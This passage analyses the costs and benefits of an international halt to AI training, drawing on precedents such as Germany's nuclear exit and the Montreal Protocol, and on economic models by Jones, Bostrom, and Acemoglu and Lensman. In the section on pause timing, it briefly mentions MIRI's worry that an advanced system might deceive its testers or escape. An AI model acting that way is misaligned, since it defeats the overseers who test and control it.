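When Germany phased out nuclear power, it had to decide how much to pay the reactors' owners. In late 2010 the government extended the permitted operating lives of the country's 17 reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision, closed eight reactors, and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023.

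The utilities sought about €19 billion. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the exit was lawful and was not expropriation. But it held that the government owed the companies some compensation for investments they had made while they could rely on the extension, and for electricity that earlier law had entitled them to produce. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. More than half went to the Swedish company Vattenfall, which had also sued before an international tribunal under an energy investment treaty. Foreign owners of AI data centres might bring similar claims against countries that have signed such treaties.

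Most of the cost fell on people who received no compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power-plant data to estimate how Germany would have produced electricity if it had not closed the first reactors. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the social cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from about 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even the low estimate for one year is more than the utilities received in total.

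Some forecasts had been far too high for a different reason. In 2012 Siemens, which had built the reactors, said Germany's nuclear exit could cost up to €1.7 trillion by 2030. That figure included the country's whole switch to renewable energy, much of which would have happened anyway. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a halt by counting all of AI's future value as lost.

Germany gave up nuclear plants that were already running, whereas a halt would leave existing AI models in use. A halt also wouldn't usually lead people to use a substitute as harmful as coal. Driving is an exception, because human drivers would cause crashes that better driverless cars might have prevented.

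### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and solvents that were destroying the ozone layer. The costs were lower than expected. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to eliminate CFCs almost entirely by 1996, and the estimate had dropped to $2.45. Carmakers predicted that replacing CFCs in air conditioning would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. The actual increase was $40 to $400.

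The forecasts were wrong mainly because companies found substitutes faster than expected. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs but found they could use water or skip the cleaning.

Since 1991, richer countries have contributed more than $4 billion to a fund that helps developing countries comply. Developing countries also got ten extra years to do so. The fund covers the cost of switching, minus any savings. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment that will save it $1 million in running costs, the fund pays $2 million. A similar fund could pay a university in Kenya to move its chips to a monitored facility, but it would not compensate Kenya for going without better AI.

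When the US government limited CFC production, it gave existing producers free permits for the amount they could still make. Growing scarcity pushed up prices, which gave these chemical companies a windfall. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to capture it. If a halt raised the profits of companies that already had the best models, a similar tax could help pay for retraining workers or moving small chip clusters.

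The low cost of the Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to the cost of a halt. Chemists were free to look for replacements for CFCs, and the best replacements did the same job. The draft agreement would restrict comparable research on general-purpose AI, so companies could develop only narrow substitutes, and some of the lost uses may have no substitute.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

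In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects. Some scientists objected that it covered work needed for vaccines and drugs, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that researchers could test treatments. The National Institutes of Health later exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other eleven had to wait until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing each proposal.

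Nobody seems to have calculated what the pause cost. Assuming each of the eleven projects would have received $500,000 a year, they lost about $17 million over 38 months. But the government kept that money and could spend it on other research, so the real loss was what researchers would have learned from the experiments. The pause also disrupted researchers' careers, and they had little claim to compensation because nobody is entitled to a future grant.

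Nearly half the projects eventually qualified for an exemption, so the first order was much too broad. A halt to AI training could likewise block medical AI that should be exempt. The pause was otherwise far easier to enforce than a halt would be, because it affected a few laboratories that depended on federal money, and the government could stop most of the work by withholding it. AI developers have private investors, so a halt would need laws and inspectors.

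### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. In 2024 a Philippine court stopped its cultivation over safety concerns.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They assumed the rice was ready from the early 2000s and blamed the delay on opposition to genetically modified crops. They calculated that, to justify waiting, the Indian government would have had to believe that approving the rice would cost at least $199 million a year.

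The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this account. They argue that the rice was not ready, because breeders were still struggling to produce plants that yielded as much as local varieties. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. If farmers could have had a usable variety for only the last two years of the decade, opposition would account for roughly a fifth of the estimated loss, or 280,000 years of life. Vitamin capsules and fortified foods could also have prevented some of that loss.

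Estimates of how much a halt would harm patients have the same weakness. Someone who multiplies a disease's annual deaths by the years of delay assumes that AI would otherwise have produced a cure on time and that doctors would have used it. This can overstate the harm, but estimates can also be too low because people easily overlook treatments that nobody has invented yet.

Golden Rice was a specific product whose benefits researchers could try to measure. Its closest counterpart in AI is a narrow medical system, which the draft agreement could exempt. The families who went without the rice received no compensation. Patients who waited longer for a treatment because of a halt would probably receive none either, since few could prove that AI would have produced it in time.

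## How large a cost would the reduction in risk justify?

Wesseler and Zilberman calculated how costly Golden Rice would have to be to justify India's wait. The same approach can show how much a halt would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe to justify its cost. US agencies value preventing one expected death at $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. At that value, lowering a person's chance of dying by one percentage point is worth $100,000.

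### The break-even reduction in risk

US GDP is about $86,000 per person, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. A halt that cost 5 percent of GDP would cost each American $4,300 a year, or $43,000 over ten years. Dividing that by $10 million shows that, to break even, the halt would have to lower each person's chance of dying by 0.43 percentage points, which is like saving about 1.5 million of 340 million Americans.

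The general formula is:

*required fall in risk = c × y × D / L*

Here *c* is the share of GDP lost each year, *y* is GDP per person, *D* is the length of the halt in years and *L* is the value of a statistical life.

| Yearly cost (share of GDP) | 5-year halt | 10-year halt | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 points | 0.09 points | 0.17 points |
| 5% | 0.22 points | 0.43 points | 0.86 points |
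| 10% | 0.43 points | 0.86 points | 1.72 points |
| 20% | 0.86 points | 1.72 points | 3.44 points |

Discounting has a limited effect on the result because it applies to both the cost and the benefit. At 3 percent a year, the present value of the $43,000 is about $37,000. If the catastrophe would have come at the end of the ten years, the present value of the $10 million is about $7.4 million. The required fall in risk then rises only to 0.49 percentage points.

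### How large do experts think the risk is?

If AI had only a 0.3 percent chance of killing everyone, a halt that cost $43,000 per person would not be worth it even if it eliminated that risk. If the chance were 1 percent, the halt would have to remove at least 43 percent of the risk to be worth the cost. If it were 5 percent, the halt would have to remove about a twelfth.

In the largest survey, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, more than 2,500 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly lead to disaster. Others think the risk is negligible. Nobody can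 check these estimates against past cases, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects.

When experts disagree this much, the average of their risk estimates matters more than the median. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 50 percent. The overall risk is then about 5 percent, nearly all of it from the pessimists' view. A government could think the pessimists were probably wrong and still find a halt worthwhile. But the result depends heavily on how much weight the pessimists' view deserves, which no survey can determine.

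### If a halt gives up fast growth or medical progress

The cost of 5 percent of GDP is an assumption. The table below compares it with larger losses from a ten-year halt, using the growth and health assumptions from the earlier estimates of delay. "Impossible" means even removing all of the risk would not justify the cost.

| What the halt gives up | Cost per person | Required fall in risk | Share to remove if the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
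|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of GDP for ten years | $43,000 | 0.43 points | 43% | 4% | 1% |
| Half a point of growth a year, never recovered | $153,000 | 1.5 points | Impossible | 15% | 3% |
| A doubling of the pace of medical progress | $282,000 | 2.8 points | Impossible | 28% | 6% |
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | $547,000 | 5.5 points | Impossible | 55% | 11% |
| A tenfold pace of medical progress | $2.5 million | 25 points | Impossible | Impossible | 51% |

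The second row counts losses over 40 years, roughly the remaining life of an average American. The row on 10 percent growth counts only the ten years of the halt. The medical rows assume that researchers never make up the lost time.

Someone who expects a 1 percent risk and large benefits should oppose a ten-year halt. At a 10 percent risk, a halt could be worth the loss of very fast growth, but not the loss of the medical revolution that Amodei hopes for.

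Risk and benefit probably rise together, though. An AI that could do a century of biology in a decade could also do enormous harm, so it would be odd to combine the benefits in the last row with the risk from a much less capable chatbot.

### Comparing AI with Covid-19

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. He argues that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. For a 1 percent risk over the next two decades, he suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

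Spending 5 percent of GDP for twenty years would come to $86,000 per person. To justify that cost, the spending would have to eliminate most of a 1 percent risk (0.86 percentage points).

The Covid comparison also leaves out how many deaths the lost output prevented. At today's income, 4 percent of one year's GDP is $3,440 per person. That is worth spending if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, which would save about 117,000 American lives. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

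Jones then builds a model in which people choose how much income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can lower it to 0.5 percent at most. Spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

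These results seem too high. In the main case, each American would pay about $136,000 over ten years to lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost.

Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk. If all ten years of cost were included, the best amount to spend in that case would be zero, because the first $860 per person, or 1 percent of one year's GDP, would buy only about $350 worth of safety. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending would start to pay for itself at a risk of about 2.5 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two expert survey medians, the best amount would be roughly 8 percent of GDP a year.

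Jones's model is also about spending to make AI safer, which need not involve a halt. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and that 1 percent of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. If research on that scale could lower the risk from 5 percent to 3 percent without a halt, the added benefit of a halt would be only its reduction of the remaining 3 percent risk.

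### How much is extra wealth worth?

The table of losses above treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. But if AI made people several times richer, an extra $1,000 would matter less to them than it does now. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth, and found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

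Economists use a number called gamma to describe how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. When gamma is 2, the wellbeing from a year of life is then:

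*u = 7 − 1/c*

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and death counts as zero. Today's consumption gives a wellbeing of 6. Doubling it gives 6.5, and doubling it again gives 6.75. Even infinite wealth gives no more than 7, so someone who gambled their life for it would be risking 6 to gain 1.

The next table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in Jones's model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

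| Gamma | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the results for a gamma of 1 unappealing, because that value implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. At a gamma of 2 or 3, the survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are higher than the risk worth taking for faster growth alone, but well below the risk worth taking if AI also halves the death rate. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, because each one gives people more time to enjoy what they have.

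The economic case against a halt therefore depends more on medicine than on growth. If a halt exempted narrow medical systems, and those systems could deliver much of the improvement in medicine, people would have less reason to accept a large risk for the rest.

Jones's model offers only a choice between using AI and never using it, though he acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results favour a pause in some cases.

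### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

A delay can also be valuable because it gives people time to find out how large the risk is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which sectors can switch one at a time from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to cause a disaster, some sectors can go back to the old one, but others cannot and must bear the damage.

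In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so the chance of danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what they produce.

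With these numbers, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption is slower in the second case because a more powerful technology can do more damage. When the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

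Firms would adopt the technology too early on their own, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use and temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

This argument supports slow adoption more clearly than it supports a halt to training. In the model, the technology keeps improving while most sectors wait, and society learns about the danger even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Under a halt, nobody would build superintelligence, so ten years without a disaster would reveal almost nothing about whether it was safe. Researchers would have to learn from existing models and from theory. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors.

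Their model also does not include rival countries. Quartz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has raised the possibility of another country developing more dangerous AI during a halt.

### Bostrom's argument against a long wait

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the danger of superintelligence widely known, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could lose a great deal by waiting too long for it. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. Staying as we are isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

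Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

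Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The wait that gives the most expected years of life is:

*wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m₀* (1 in 40) before the launch and *m₁* (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. If the part in square brackets is less than 1, it is best to launch at once.

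Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. The risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, but about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes that year. These effects nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk is 50 percent, the same research removes 5 percentage points in the first year, and the best wait is more than nine years.

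The table shows how the best wait changes with other assumptions. In every case, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first three columns of results are Bostrom's, and the last applies his formula to a smaller medical gain.

| Risk of launching today | 1,400 years of life | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and life twice as good | 60 years of life, no discounting |
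|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17 years | 13 years | 26 years |

How long to wait depends more on the assumed medical gains than on the discount rate. At a 20 percent risk, someone who expects superintelligence to add 20 years of life should wait 11 years, compared with eight months for someone who expects it to add more than a thousand.

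The speed of safety research matters too, but faster research does not always shorten the wait. If research removes half of the risk each year, waiting a few years is enough. If it removes only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once even at a 50 percent risk. Long waits make sense when the danger is very high and research makes slow but real progress. At a 95 percent risk with 1 percent progress a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 31 years, or 93 years with 3 percent discounting. So someone as pessimistic as MIRI could accept Bostrom's method and still support a decades-long halt.

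### When should the pause come?

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system close to superintelligence, because researchers could test that system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and then 5 percent. He finds that the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

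A halt under the draft agreement would keep new models far smaller than the largest existing ones, so researchers would never get the advanced system that Bostrom wants them to study. MIRI answers that such a system might already be too dangerous to study. If it could deceive its testers or escape, the period that Bostrom expects to be most useful for safety research would also be the most dangerous. His model places all the risk at launch, so it leaves out any chance of disaster during testing.

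Medical progress during a halt would strengthen the case for waiting. In one version of the model, the death rate before the launch falls as low as it would with superintelligence. With a 50 percent initial risk, this lengthens the best pause in the scenario above from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. Exemptions for medical AI would therefore make a long halt easier to justify, even under Bostrom's assumptions, if they produced treatments that greatly extended life.

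### Objections to counting only life expectancy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. Many people care about their children's future and humanity's survival, and would refuse a 20 percent chance of extinction in return for a very long life. Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

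In another version of the model, Bostrom allows for some reluctance to gamble by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. The optimal delays are then somewhat longer. He also considers people's concern for one another, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe.

That argument covers only people alive today and treats everyone's death as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. In the simple version, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Jones makes the same assumption in his 2023 paper and notes that many people see the two cases differently. If extinction is worse than that sum, the acceptable risk is lower in both models.

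In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he does not think people should base the whole decision on the interests of those now alive. He sees their interests as one part of a more complex moral view, and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. Häggström regards such caveats as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers might take literally. The caveats do mean that, even if the paper's assumptions are right, it shows only which policy is best for people now alive.

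People have different interests in when the launch happens. An 80-year-old with cancer may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for decades. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### What if a halt only postpones the risk?

The break-even sum assumes that a halt makes a catastrophe less likely. But it might only delay one, for example if safety researchers learned nothing useful and governments eventually lifted the halt. A delay would still have some value, because someone with 40 years left who dies in ten years instead of today keeps a quarter of their remaining life, worth about $2.5 million. At a 10 percent risk, a ten-year delay is therefore worth $250,000 per person, nearly six times the $43,000 cost.

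The break-even risk in this case is about 1.7 percent, whether the halt lasts five years or twenty, because the cost and the extra years of life grow at the same rate.

This result does not hold if the halt also slows medicine. Postponing a 10 percent risk by ten years gives the average person one extra year of life. If medical progress would otherwise have been twice as fast during those ten years, losing that gain would take away one year. The two effects would cancel out, so the halt would not be worth the lost GDP. To justify giving up large medical gains, a halt has to make AI safer, or at least let researchers find out that it was already safe.

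A halt could also make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the halt ended, without society having had a chance to adjust to the steps in between. Some countries might continue training in secret. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the powers needed to enforce a halt could help an authoritarian government.

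The draft agreement's limits on algorithm research and chip production would reduce the danger of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, but they would also increase the cost of the halt. Even with these limits, existing data centres could train a model far above the ceiling within hours of the halt ending. The coalition could raise the ceiling in stages to prevent a rush.

A government can include these dangers in its calculation. Suppose a successful halt would lower the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, but there is an even chance that the halt fails and raises the risk to 11 percent. On average, the halt lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That is enough to justify a cost of 5 percent of GDP for ten years, or a small permanent loss of growth, but not forgoing a doubling in medical progress. If failure raised the risk to 15 percent, the halt would not change the risk on average.

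### Future generations

The calculations so far leave out people who have not been born. In his 2025 paper, Jones considers adding just one future generation, the same size as today's population. He counts each of these lives as worth twice that of an average living adult, who has already lived about half of their life. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. A halt costing 5 percent of GDP for ten years would then need to reduce the risk by 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.43.

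Counting many more generations would make almost any permanent reduction in risk worthwhile. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* argues that even a very long delay could be justified if it made humanity more likely to survive, because so many people could live in the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, objects to treating AI as a special case, since governments use ordinary methods to decide on housing, medicine and even war.

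Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's 2023 model, if AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with a gamma of 3 and infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 percent. This is mainly because the birth rate in the model stays the same, so longer lives lead to an ever larger population. Someone who values longer lives but does not think a larger population is better in itself would accept a much lower risk.

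A halt matters to future generations mainly if it permanently changes humanity's chance of survival. Postponing extinction by ten years would do little for people who might have lived centuries from now. A permanent halt could protect them from superintelligence, but it would also deny them its benefits. Bostrom fears that a temporary halt could accidentally become permanent, because leaders might judge a short extension worthwhile each time the end date approached.
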